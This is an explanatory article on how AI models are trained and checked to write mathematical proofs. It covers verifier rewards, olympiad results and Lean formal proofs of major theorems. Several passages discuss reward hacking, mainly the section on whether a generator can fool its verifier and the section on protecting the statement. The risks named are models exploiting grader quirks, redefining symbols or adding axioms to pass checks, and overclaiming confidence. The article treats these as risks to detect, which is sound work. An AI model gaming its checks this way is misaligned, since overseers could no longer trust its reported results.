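The generator gets a reward of 0 if it declares a worthless proof perfect, 0.24 if it marks that proof 0, and 1 if it writes a valid proof and marks it correctly. For any given proof, an accurate mark always gets the highest reward. A better proof, however it is marked, always gets more than a worse one marked accurately, so the generator can't gain by writing a bad proof and admitting that it is bad.

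The self-assessment term matters most on problems the generator can't solve. Suppose it writes eight worthless proofs of the same statement, and scores two as 0 and the other six as perfect. The two proofs it scored correctly each earn a reward of 0.24, and the other six earn 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, as in the earlier group of eight with two right answers. An answer-only reward would give all eight failures the same score, so the model would learn nothing from them.

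The reward is less effective at encouraging caution. Suppose a proof will score 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Declaring it perfect earns p on average, and marking it 0 earns

0.76p + 0.24(1−p) = 0.24 + 0.52p.

Declaring a proof perfect earns a higher expected reward whenever p, the probability that the proof is valid, is above one half. The best policy for a proof with a 60 percent chance of being valid is therefore to claim full marks, and this claim will be wrong 40 percent of the time. A reader who wants full marks to mean near certainty needs evidence beyond the generator's own rating.

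### Labelling new proofs by repeated checks

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find and the verifier needs new training examples. Expert labels for these are slow to produce, so Shao and colleagues automated the work:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times, independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, several rounds of meta-verification judge whether the fault is real. The analysis stands if a majority confirm it.
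3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault stands, it gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, which is why the meta-verification step helps. The previous section considered a verifier that finds a flaw 30 percent of the time and wrongly objects to 5 percent of valid proofs. Eight such checks miss 6 percent of invalid proofs, if the checks are independent, but reject a third of the valid ones. Now suppose meta-verification throws out nine in ten false objections and, by mistake, one in ten real ones. Eight checks then miss

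0.73⁸ ≈ 0.08

of the invalid proofs, and a valid proof survives with probability

0.995⁸ ≈ 0.96.

The procedure now loses 4 percent of the valid proofs instead of 34 percent, and misses only slightly more of the invalid ones.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no rate of agreement. More checks also can't help if the verifier always misses a certain kind of flaw. Proofs with that flaw get a label of 1, and the next verifier is trained to rate such proofs as valid.

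### Sixty-four proofs and sixty-four checks

The trained model can write a proof, assess it and revise it in one process. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a much larger search. The model first writes 64 proofs of a statement and analyses each one 64 times. In each round, the program keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that found faults. The model then revises each proof in response to each analysis, which adds 512 new proofs to the pool. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

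Running 64 checks can expose errors that a few would miss. Each check has a 5 percent chance of finding the subtle flaws described in the previous section, so these flaws usually get past eight independent checks but get past 64 only 4 percent of the time. Valid proofs must also pass every check. If each check wrongly objected to 5 percent of them, only 4 percent would pass all 64. At a false-objection rate of 0.5 percent, 73 percent would pass. A search this strict is therefore practical only if the verifier rarely objects to valid proofs.

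The next table shows the main results and who marked them. The Putnam 2025 entry is the *Beyond Benchmarks* result mentioned earlier, for V3.2-Speciale using DeepSeekMath-V2's search method.

| Test | Result | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved (83.3%) | Experts in DeepSeek's study |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another (73.8%) | Experts in DeepSeek's study |
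| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points | Experts in DeepSeek's study |
| Putnam 2025 (V3.2-Speciale) | 86% | Official contest markers |
| IMO Shortlist 2024 | Scores rose as the model made more revisions | DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier |

The last two rows are weak evidence that the proofs are valid. DeepSeek's generator learned to satisfy earlier versions of the verifier that graded its proofs, while GPT-5 and Gemini did not, so the comparison favours DeepSeek's model.

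The expert marks are much more persuasive. The model solved eleven of the twelve problems on the 2024 Putnam completely and the other with minor errors, while the best human score was 90. But the 2024 contests were held well before the model's release, so its training data may have included their problems. V3.2-Speciale's score on the 2025 Putnam was marked the most independently.

A language model's marks also provide a partial check on whether the experts were generous. The experts gave DeepSeekMath-V2 80.2 percent on IMO-ProofBench, the proof part of IMO-Bench. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a language model to mark the same proofs and reported a score of 78.6 percent.

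### What the Nemotron recipe changed

In September 2026, NVIDIA's researchers published *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, the most detailed account so far of a system that wrote proofs for an official contest. It describes how they trained and ran Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters. Official IMO markers gave the system's solutions to the 2026 contest 30 points out of 42, one more than the threshold for a gold medal. The system solved four of the six problems completely and earned one point each on problems 3 and 6.

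The researchers made two specialised versions of the general release. They trained one by supervised fine-tuning on 414,890 examples, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro had helped to generate from about 15,800 problems. Of these examples, 58,543 were first attempts at a proof and 67,971 were revisions. The other 70 percent were examples of judging proofs, either analyses of proofs or checks on those analyses.

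The researchers trained the other version with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the general release had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. They based the reward on DeepSeekMath-V2's but dropped the self-assessment term, leaving only the score for the proof. Their system reached gold-medal level without that term, but they did not compare the two rewards, so the result does not show whether the term would have helped.

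During the contest, the general release and both specialists wrote 384 first attempts at each problem, following eight sets of instructions. Each specialist then judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks, and otherwise revised the most promising attempts for up to eight rounds. Finally, all three versions served as a panel to choose among the surviving candidates.

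To find out what had helped, the researchers ran each version alone on 30 problems worth 210 points, with three other language models as the jury. The columns for rounds 1 and 8 count only problems where the system had accepted a proof. The last column also counts its best remaining proof for each of the other problems.

| System | Round 1 | Round 8 | All 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 34 | 145 | 162 |
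| Fine-tuned version | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| All three together | 91 | 167 | 188 |

Fine-tuning doubled the score in the first round, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the eighth. Reinforcement learning added 18 points to the final score. The general release was already strong, and the later rounds raised its score more than either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning did.

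Those later rounds contributed less than the table suggests, because its first two columns give zero points to a valid proof that the system hadn't yet accepted. In a related test, the researchers scored the best first-round proof for every problem, whether or not the system had accepted it. With 128 attempts per problem, the reinforcement-learning version earned 135 points. Its final total was 180, which suggests that revision added about 45 points, still more than twice the gain from reinforcement learning.

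Variety among the attempts mattered more than their number. Doubling the reinforcement-learning version's first attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score from 135 to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the fine-tuned version raised it to 159 and generated about as much text as the doubling.

Weak early proofs were also worth keeping. When the researchers tried to save computation by dropping proofs after three quick judgements, the filter discarded an early proof that later led to an accepted one on 44 percent of the problems they examined. Expert reviewers checked the accepted proofs in 14 of these cases and found 13 fully correct.

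### Marking schemes as a reward

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier grades proofs using general rules and doesn't need a reference solution. A cheaper approach is to give the grader a marking scheme for each problem. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a model with only four billion parameters.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems collected with solutions. Each scheme divides seven points among intermediate results, lists claims that earn no points, and caps the marks for certain incomplete arguments. These last two features partly address Evan Chen's objection to additive schemes. During training, a 20-billion-parameter model marked each proof against the problem's scheme, and the mark served as the reward for GRPO.

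Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. They included incorrect proofs because these might still teach useful writing habits. The fine-tuned model often imitated the surface features of a long proof, repeating itself or digressing until it reached its length limit. Reinforcement learning reduced this problem.

The table shows scores in percent after each stage. Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof tests. The last column shows final-answer accuracy on the short-answer part of IMO-Bench.

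| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With a search at test time | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

Reinforcement learning made a clear difference on one proof test and almost none on the other. It also raised final-answer accuracy by ten points, although the researchers did not train the model on answer-only questions. Training a model to justify its arguments can evidently help it find answers too. The search produced most of the remaining gain and used about 22 times as much text as a single response.

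An experienced evaluator also compared the models' writing. The starting model's proofs often had obvious flaws, such as circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, which the evaluator attributed to training for final answers. The trained model wrote clearer, more explicit proofs but still relied heavily on long calculations in geometry.

The model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* is larger than QED-Nano, but it uses only about three billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. With repeated rounds of checking and revision, it scored 72.9 percent on IMO-ProofBench, as graded by a model. On the harder half of the test, its score rose from 40.7 percent in the first round to 53.4 percent in the fifth.

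### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published much less about how they trained their models to write proofs. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, both companies' systems wrote their 2025 IMO solutions in ordinary mathematical language and earned full marks on five problems. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that the training behind such systems was largely undisclosed.

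Google DeepMind has revealed more about how it uses a trained model. Its research agent Aletheia runs Gemini Deep Think in separate roles that generate, verify and revise a proof. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists a score of 91.9 percent for Aletheia on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, compared with 65.7 percent for the version of Deep Think that won gold in 2025. The difference is evidence that checking and revision help when a model is solving a problem, but it doesn't show whether a verifier's scores also served as rewards during training.

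### Can the generator learn to fool the verifier?

The main objection to all these methods is the risk of reward hacking, which led DeepSeek to use an answer key for R1. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained with a step-scoring model can exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better.

An answer key has a similar weakness, because it rewards every unsupported right answer. A trained verifier's practical value therefore depends on whether its mistakes are rarer and harder to exploit than the answer key's. A developer can also retrain a verifier on the invalid arguments it accepted. R1's researchers had counted retraining as a drawback, but DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labels reduce the resources it requires.

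The best evidence against serious gaming comes from markers who had no part in the training. At the 2026 IMO, Nemotron's panel of 16 judgements accepted proofs of four problems, and the official markers gave all four full marks. No proof of problem 3 or 6 passed the panel before time expired, and the solutions to those two problems earned one point each. The official Putnam markers' score for V3.2-Speciale is also evidence against serious gaming.

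Changing the grader is a weaker test, but it can show whether a model has only learned one grader's quirks. QED-Nano's scores rose under Gemini 3 Pro as well as under the smaller model that supplied its rewards. GPT-5.5 also gave Nemotron higher scores as reinforcement learning went on. These results don't rule out errors that all the graders miss. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the marking schemes for QED-Nano's training, so its marks weren't fully independent.

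Qu and colleagues' evaluator checked directly whether QED-Nano was gaming the grader and found no clear sign of it. The evaluator agreed with Gemini's grades on most of the proofs in a sample, though Gemini's were sometimes slightly higher. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation for problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. Other models had often tried a similar approach, so the researchers did not think training had taught QED-Nano to deceive the grader. An invalid proof can still earn a reward through a grading mistake, even if the model has no strategy for exploiting the grader.

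Stricter grading reduces such mistakes but has a serious drawback. NVIDIA's researchers tested several panels on 300 difficult proofs, counting a proof as valid if a separate jury of models gave it seven points.

| Panel | Full marks required | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
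| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The trained versions accepted fewer invalid proofs but rejected many more valid ones, so the change came at least partly from stricter grading. Strictness suits a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, while a wrongly accepted one ends work on its problem. The same panel would be a poor choice for grading a test, because it would reject most valid proofs. Its error rates also apply only to this sample, which the researchers had deliberately filled with difficult cases.

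Even the strictest panel missed some errors. On problems 3 and 6 of the 2026 IMO, Nemotron's verifier and the jury both gave more credit than the official markers, by about two points in total. The researchers attribute this to a blind spot the models share.

One of the 25 proofs that the panel accepted on the 30 test problems was a more serious case. The jury gave 23 of the proofs full marks and another a 6 for a minor slip, but it gave this one a 0. The proof assumed that columns could be swapped, although the problem had no such symmetry, and a counterexample showed that its answer was also wrong. The three versions of Nemotron had each judged this proof eight times, and all 24 judgements gave it full marks.

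## Does a machine-checked proof settle the matter?

Nemotron's verifiers gave full marks to one invalid proof 24 times out of 24. A proof checker avoids this kind of mistake by testing every step mechanically. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, can settle whether code proves a formal statement, also written in code, but not whether that statement matches the original problem or whether a proof written in words matches the code. Both gaps mattered in autumn 2026, when AI researchers released several major proofs with Lean code.

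### What Lean checks

In the first inequality of the opening section, the solution that tries only a=b=c relies on the fact that t² + (1−t)² is never less than 1/2. In Lean, that fact and its proof take two lines:

```
theorem half_bound (t : ℝ) : t^2 + (1 - t)^2 ≥ 1/2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (2*t - 1)]
```

The first line introduces t as any real number and states the claim. The second line is the proof. It uses a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, to show that (2t−1)² is never negative. It then calls `nlinarith`, a program that tries to derive the claim from the facts available. Here the one fact is enough, because t² + (1−t)² = (2t−1)²/2 + 1/2.

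Programs like `nlinarith`, known as tactics, produce a complete record of the derivation. A small program called the kernel then checks this record against the rules of logic. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person, a tactic or a language model produced the proof.

Lean's kernel won't accept "by symmetry we may assume" without a proof that the symmetry exists. Nemotron's invalid proof assumed that columns could be swapped, and a faithful Lean version would have failed at that step. In a faithful version, the kernel would also have rejected o4-mini's attempt to get a lower bound from the fact that abc is at most 1, which the IneqMath paper labels correct.

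The kernel is still software and can have bugs. Programmers have guarded against them by writing separate versions in several languages. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, explains that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that using either one alone would miss. The public site Lean Kernel Arena runs these versions on a common set of tests.

### Lean's verdict as a reward

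A developer can give a model a formal statement to prove, with a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. An invalid argument can't earn this reward unless the checker has a bug or the formal statement is flawed. The reward also works for problems with no final answer to check against a key, such as the first problem of the 2025 USAMO.

Google DeepMind used this kind of reward to train AlphaProof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published in November 2025, according to Lean FRO. The training works as follows:

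1. A language model translates ordinary mathematics problems into millions of Lean statements.
2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. A neural network proposes tactics, Lean applies them and returns whatever remains to be proved, and a search program decides which branches to explore.
3. When Lean accepts a proof, the network learns from the successful steps and becomes more likely to propose similar ones.

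Like an answer-only reward, a reward for machine-checked proofs gives the model nothing to learn from a problem it never solves. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof therefore generates many variants of the target problem and trains on those first. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored at the silver-medal level. But people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system needed days of computation, while contestants had nine hours.

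A mistranslated statement does less harm in this kind of training than an error in an answer key, because the model still has to write a valid proof, even if the statement it proves is not the intended one. The main exception is a statement with contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could learn to look for contradictions instead of doing the mathematics.

### What the kernel cannot check

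When someone reads a problem and a solution in ordinary language and then hears that Lean has accepted the proof, they need answers to three separate questions.

| Question | What can answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code prove the formal statement? | The kernel | A step that doesn't follow |
| Does the formal statement match the intended problem? | A person or a language model | A statement that covers only a=b=c |
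| Does the written proof match the code? | A person or a language model | A paper and its code that contain different arguments |

Only the first question has a mechanical answer. To see how the formal statement can go wrong, suppose a model has to translate the first inequality into Lean. Leaving aside the separate task of showing that the bound can be reached, a correct version is:

```
∀ a b c : ℝ, √(a^2 + (1-b)^2) + √(b^2 + (1-c)^2)
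  + √(c^2 + (1-a)^2) ≥ 3*√2/2
```

A model that takes the usual shortcut might instead write:

```
∀ t : ℝ, 3*√(t^2 + (1-t)^2) ≥ 3*√2/2
```

The second statement is true, and its proof needs little more than the two-line example above. Lean would accept it without warning that the general case is missing. The toy-case error would then be in the statement, where the kernel can't detect it.

Lean's conventions can also mislead people who don't know them. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2−3 is 0, and division by zero gives 0 instead of an error. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean.

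A definition can also be empty or wrong. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean proof that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It stressed that the proof did not use `sorry`, a command that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof with a warning. A reader quickly pointed to a line labelled, in Spanish, as a stub (a placeholder) for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. A theorem about a placeholder doesn't establish anything about the real function, even if Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

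### Protecting the statement

A model pushed to produce an accepted proof might redefine a symbol so that a hard claim becomes trivial, or add the desired conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. In May 2025, Rute (2025) proposed an official tool that would check proofs in a trusted kernel and list the axioms they use.

Comparator, a later tool, does this and also guards against changes to the statement. A person supplies a trusted file with the statement but no proof, and the model supplies a second file with its proof. Comparator checks that the theorem in the second file means the same as the one in the first, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. *Beyond Benchmarks* explains that MathArena's researchers use the tool to stop models from exploiting Lean's syntax to alter a statement. Anthropic calls it the standard validation tool. Comparator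 can't detect when the trusted file itself misstates the problem.

That risk is greater when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a problem in ordinary language and divides the work among several models. One solves the problem in prose, and another turns the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement. A judge compares this statement with the original problem and rejects it if it leaves out a condition, changes a constant or makes the problem trivial. If the statement passes, another model tries to write the proof, using the prose solution as a plan.

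If Lean rejects the proof, a second judge decides whether the mathematics or the code is at fault. The proof goes back for repair if the error is in the code, and the problem goes back to the first model if the error is mathematical. In one AIME problem, the first model wrote π⁷ instead of π⁶. The failed Lean proof exposed the error, and the model worked out the solution again.

The system produced accepted proofs for all 93 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT, whichever of four models solved the problems in prose. The average gain over the same models working alone ranged from 8.6 to 25.8 percentage points. Leang and colleagues also report that a version using a seven-billion-parameter model for the prose solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO.

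They call the result a "soft" certificate because the judge that approves the statement is a language model and can make mistakes. Judging a statement is easier than judging a whole proof, since a statement is usually much shorter. The AIME and HMMT have answer keys, which provide some outside evidence that the certificates are sound, but a new research problem has no key.

Magenta does not compare the finished Lean proof with the prose solution, so it could return both even if the prose contains a false step that the proof-writing model avoided. If the Lean statement is right, a reader can trust the answer, but not every line of the explanation.

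### What formal proofs cost

Models are much worse at writing proofs in Lean than in prose. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues tested formal provers on a subset of PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems with formal statements. The best prover solved under 19 percent of the subset, about a quarter of what Gemini 2.5 Pro solved in prose.

The best systems have since improved a lot. Leang and colleagues cite a score of 70 percent on PutnamBench, although they note that the leading provers tend to be closed or to need large models and long searches. PutnamBench supplies formal statements written by people, so its scores don't reflect the risk of mistranslating a problem.

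Proving research results in Lean is harder still. MathArena's ArXivLean test has 41 statements from papers published in March and April 2026. A language model translated the statements into Lean, and a human expert checked the translations. Models could run Lean, search its libraries and save useful lemmas. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each scored 17.1 percent, or seven of the 41, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14.6 percent. GPT-5.5 had scored 98 percent on the 2026 USAMO and 74 percent on research questions that ask only for an answer.

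The problems in these tests differ, so the scores don't isolate the added difficulty of writing proofs in Lean. Some ArXivLean problems involve mathematics that nobody had put into Lean, and one proof can take thousands of lines. A standard theorem that a prose proof can cite in half a sentence needs a version in code before a Lean proof can use it.

*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty of single steps separately from that of whole proofs. The researchers divided textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 steps. For each step, a model receives the facts established so far and must prove the next claim in Lean. The researchers also asked models to prove the complete exercises without those intermediate facts. The table shows results for 280 steps and the 280 exercises they came from, with eight attempts at each.

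| Model | Single steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Goedel-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |

The last two models are small specialised provers. They did much worse than the general-purpose models on single steps but slightly better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on whole exercises.

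Some of the drop from steps to exercises is simple arithmetic. An exercise has 8.7 steps on average. If a model had an independent 87.9 percent chance of proving each one, it would finish an exercise of that length about a third of the time:

0.879⁸·⁷ ≈ 0.33.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 did worse than this, probably because they also had to find the intermediate claims and fit the whole proof into 8,192 tokens. That limit is low by current standards, so the scores for whole exercises probably understate what the models can do with more tokens.

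A low score in Lean doesn't necessarily mean that a model's mathematics is invalid. On MA-ProofBench, a related test described by Xie and colleagues, several models wrote many prose proofs that graders judged fully correct but almost no successful Lean proofs for the same problems. The most common faults in the Lean attempts included unfinished proofs and citations of Mathlib theorems that don't exist.

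With enough computing time, models can now produce very long formal proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. People commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. According to The Indian Express, the project produced 13 million lines of code and followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. The result is therefore evidence more about models' ability to translate known mathematics into Lean than about their ability to discover proofs.

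A reader only has to check the one-line final statement and the definitions it uses, which for Fermat's Last Theorem are whole numbers, addition and powers. The agents wrote the intermediate lemmas themselves and could have misstated some of them, but the kernel checks the whole chain, so a misstated lemma may be useless to the proof but can't make the final theorem false.

### A paper that does not match its code

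On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving a problem about these equations, one of its Millennium Prize Problems. In a 166-page paper, OpenAI claims that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time, which is called a blow-up. The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean.

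A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) concludes that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to find the mismatch, and OpenAI has confirmed it, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

The mismatch doesn't show that the theorem is false. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

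If so, the Lean check supports the paper's conclusion but not its argument, much as an answer key can confirm a solution's final answer but not its reasoning. Mathematicians have to read the paper to find out whether it contains a second valid proof or a right answer without one. Leading experts in fluid dynamics have found it hard to read, and several groups were still working through the paper and code in October.

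Hansen also gives a theoretical reason to expect such mismatches. Mathematical prose is often ambiguous, and a faithful translation has to resolve every ambiguity correctly. The paper proves that this task is harder, in a precise sense, than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in general, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. People can still check a particular translation carefully, as Hansen's team did here.

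There is also some dispute about what the theorem means. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reports that the proof uses an external force acting on the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording allows this case, but many mathematicians care more about fluids with no such force, which the proof doesn't cover. So a formal statement can match the official problem and still leave open the question that interests people most.

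### Results without a complete public record

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. It withdrew three the next day. The Indian Express reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, OpenAI also corrected several other manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their claimed results.

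In mid-October, OpenAI's repository listed Lean versions for 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42 percent. For the rest, readers had only the prose and whatever checking OpenAI had done. A faithful Lean version would expose a mistake such as a sign error that breaks an argument. One invalid step can also undermine other papers, as when two manuscripts failed because of an error in a third.

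The 300 Lean versions are strong evidence for their formal statements, but the Navier–Stokes case shows that readers still have to compare those statements with the claims in the manuscripts. Three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts are weak evidence of the overall error rate, because mathematicians had checked only a small part of the collection by then.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Another Millennium Prize Problem asks for such a proof, along with a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above that of empty space. OpenAI at first released neither its 1,147-page proof nor any code. A committee of five physicists was to study the proof and wanted to be convinced it was correct before publishing it.

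According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post very critical of the announcement, the committee later released the Lean code with a validation and an assessment but still held back the written proof. The post argues that the theorem is weaker than OpenAI's press release suggested, but doesn't dispute that the code proves its formal statement.

The argument is about what counts as existence. A compactness argument can show that a series of approximations has a limit without showing much about the limit's properties. The official description of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties, such as the mass gap. The post contends that OpenAI's theorem is of this weak kind and that OpenAI hasn't established comparable properties. If that is right, the code could be valid and still not solve even the existence part of the problem.

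Within hours of the release, other groups began using AI agents to write explanations of the code. These may help people understand the argument, but Lean checked only the code, so any of the explanations could have the same kind of mismatch as the Navier–Stokes paper.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that the function is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional written proof, which he said would be far too long for anyone to check.

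The next day, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematics library, said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of the checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes the results up to 22 November:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors.
- The five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in the hypothesis as an assumption.
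- A separate build on an isolated machine reproduced the proof file exactly, byte for byte.
- Two independently written checkers, nanoda and con-leche, accepted the complete proof. Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately, and two further checks with it were still running.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. These checkers could still all share a bug, but it would have to occur in programs that different people wrote in different ways.

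The formal statement is also unusually secure. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described how they defined the zeta function and stated the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib a year and a half earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's version. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A mistake in the definitions would probably have shown up in that test.

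This is therefore much stronger evidence than the Navier–Stokes paper or the unformalised manuscripts offer. The proof is almost certainly valid, although nobody has read it all. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Alpöge has said he doesn't fully understand all the methods either.

In early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Researchers are now trying to turn the code into an explanation that people can follow. They will have to check that explanation separately, because Lean has checked only the code.
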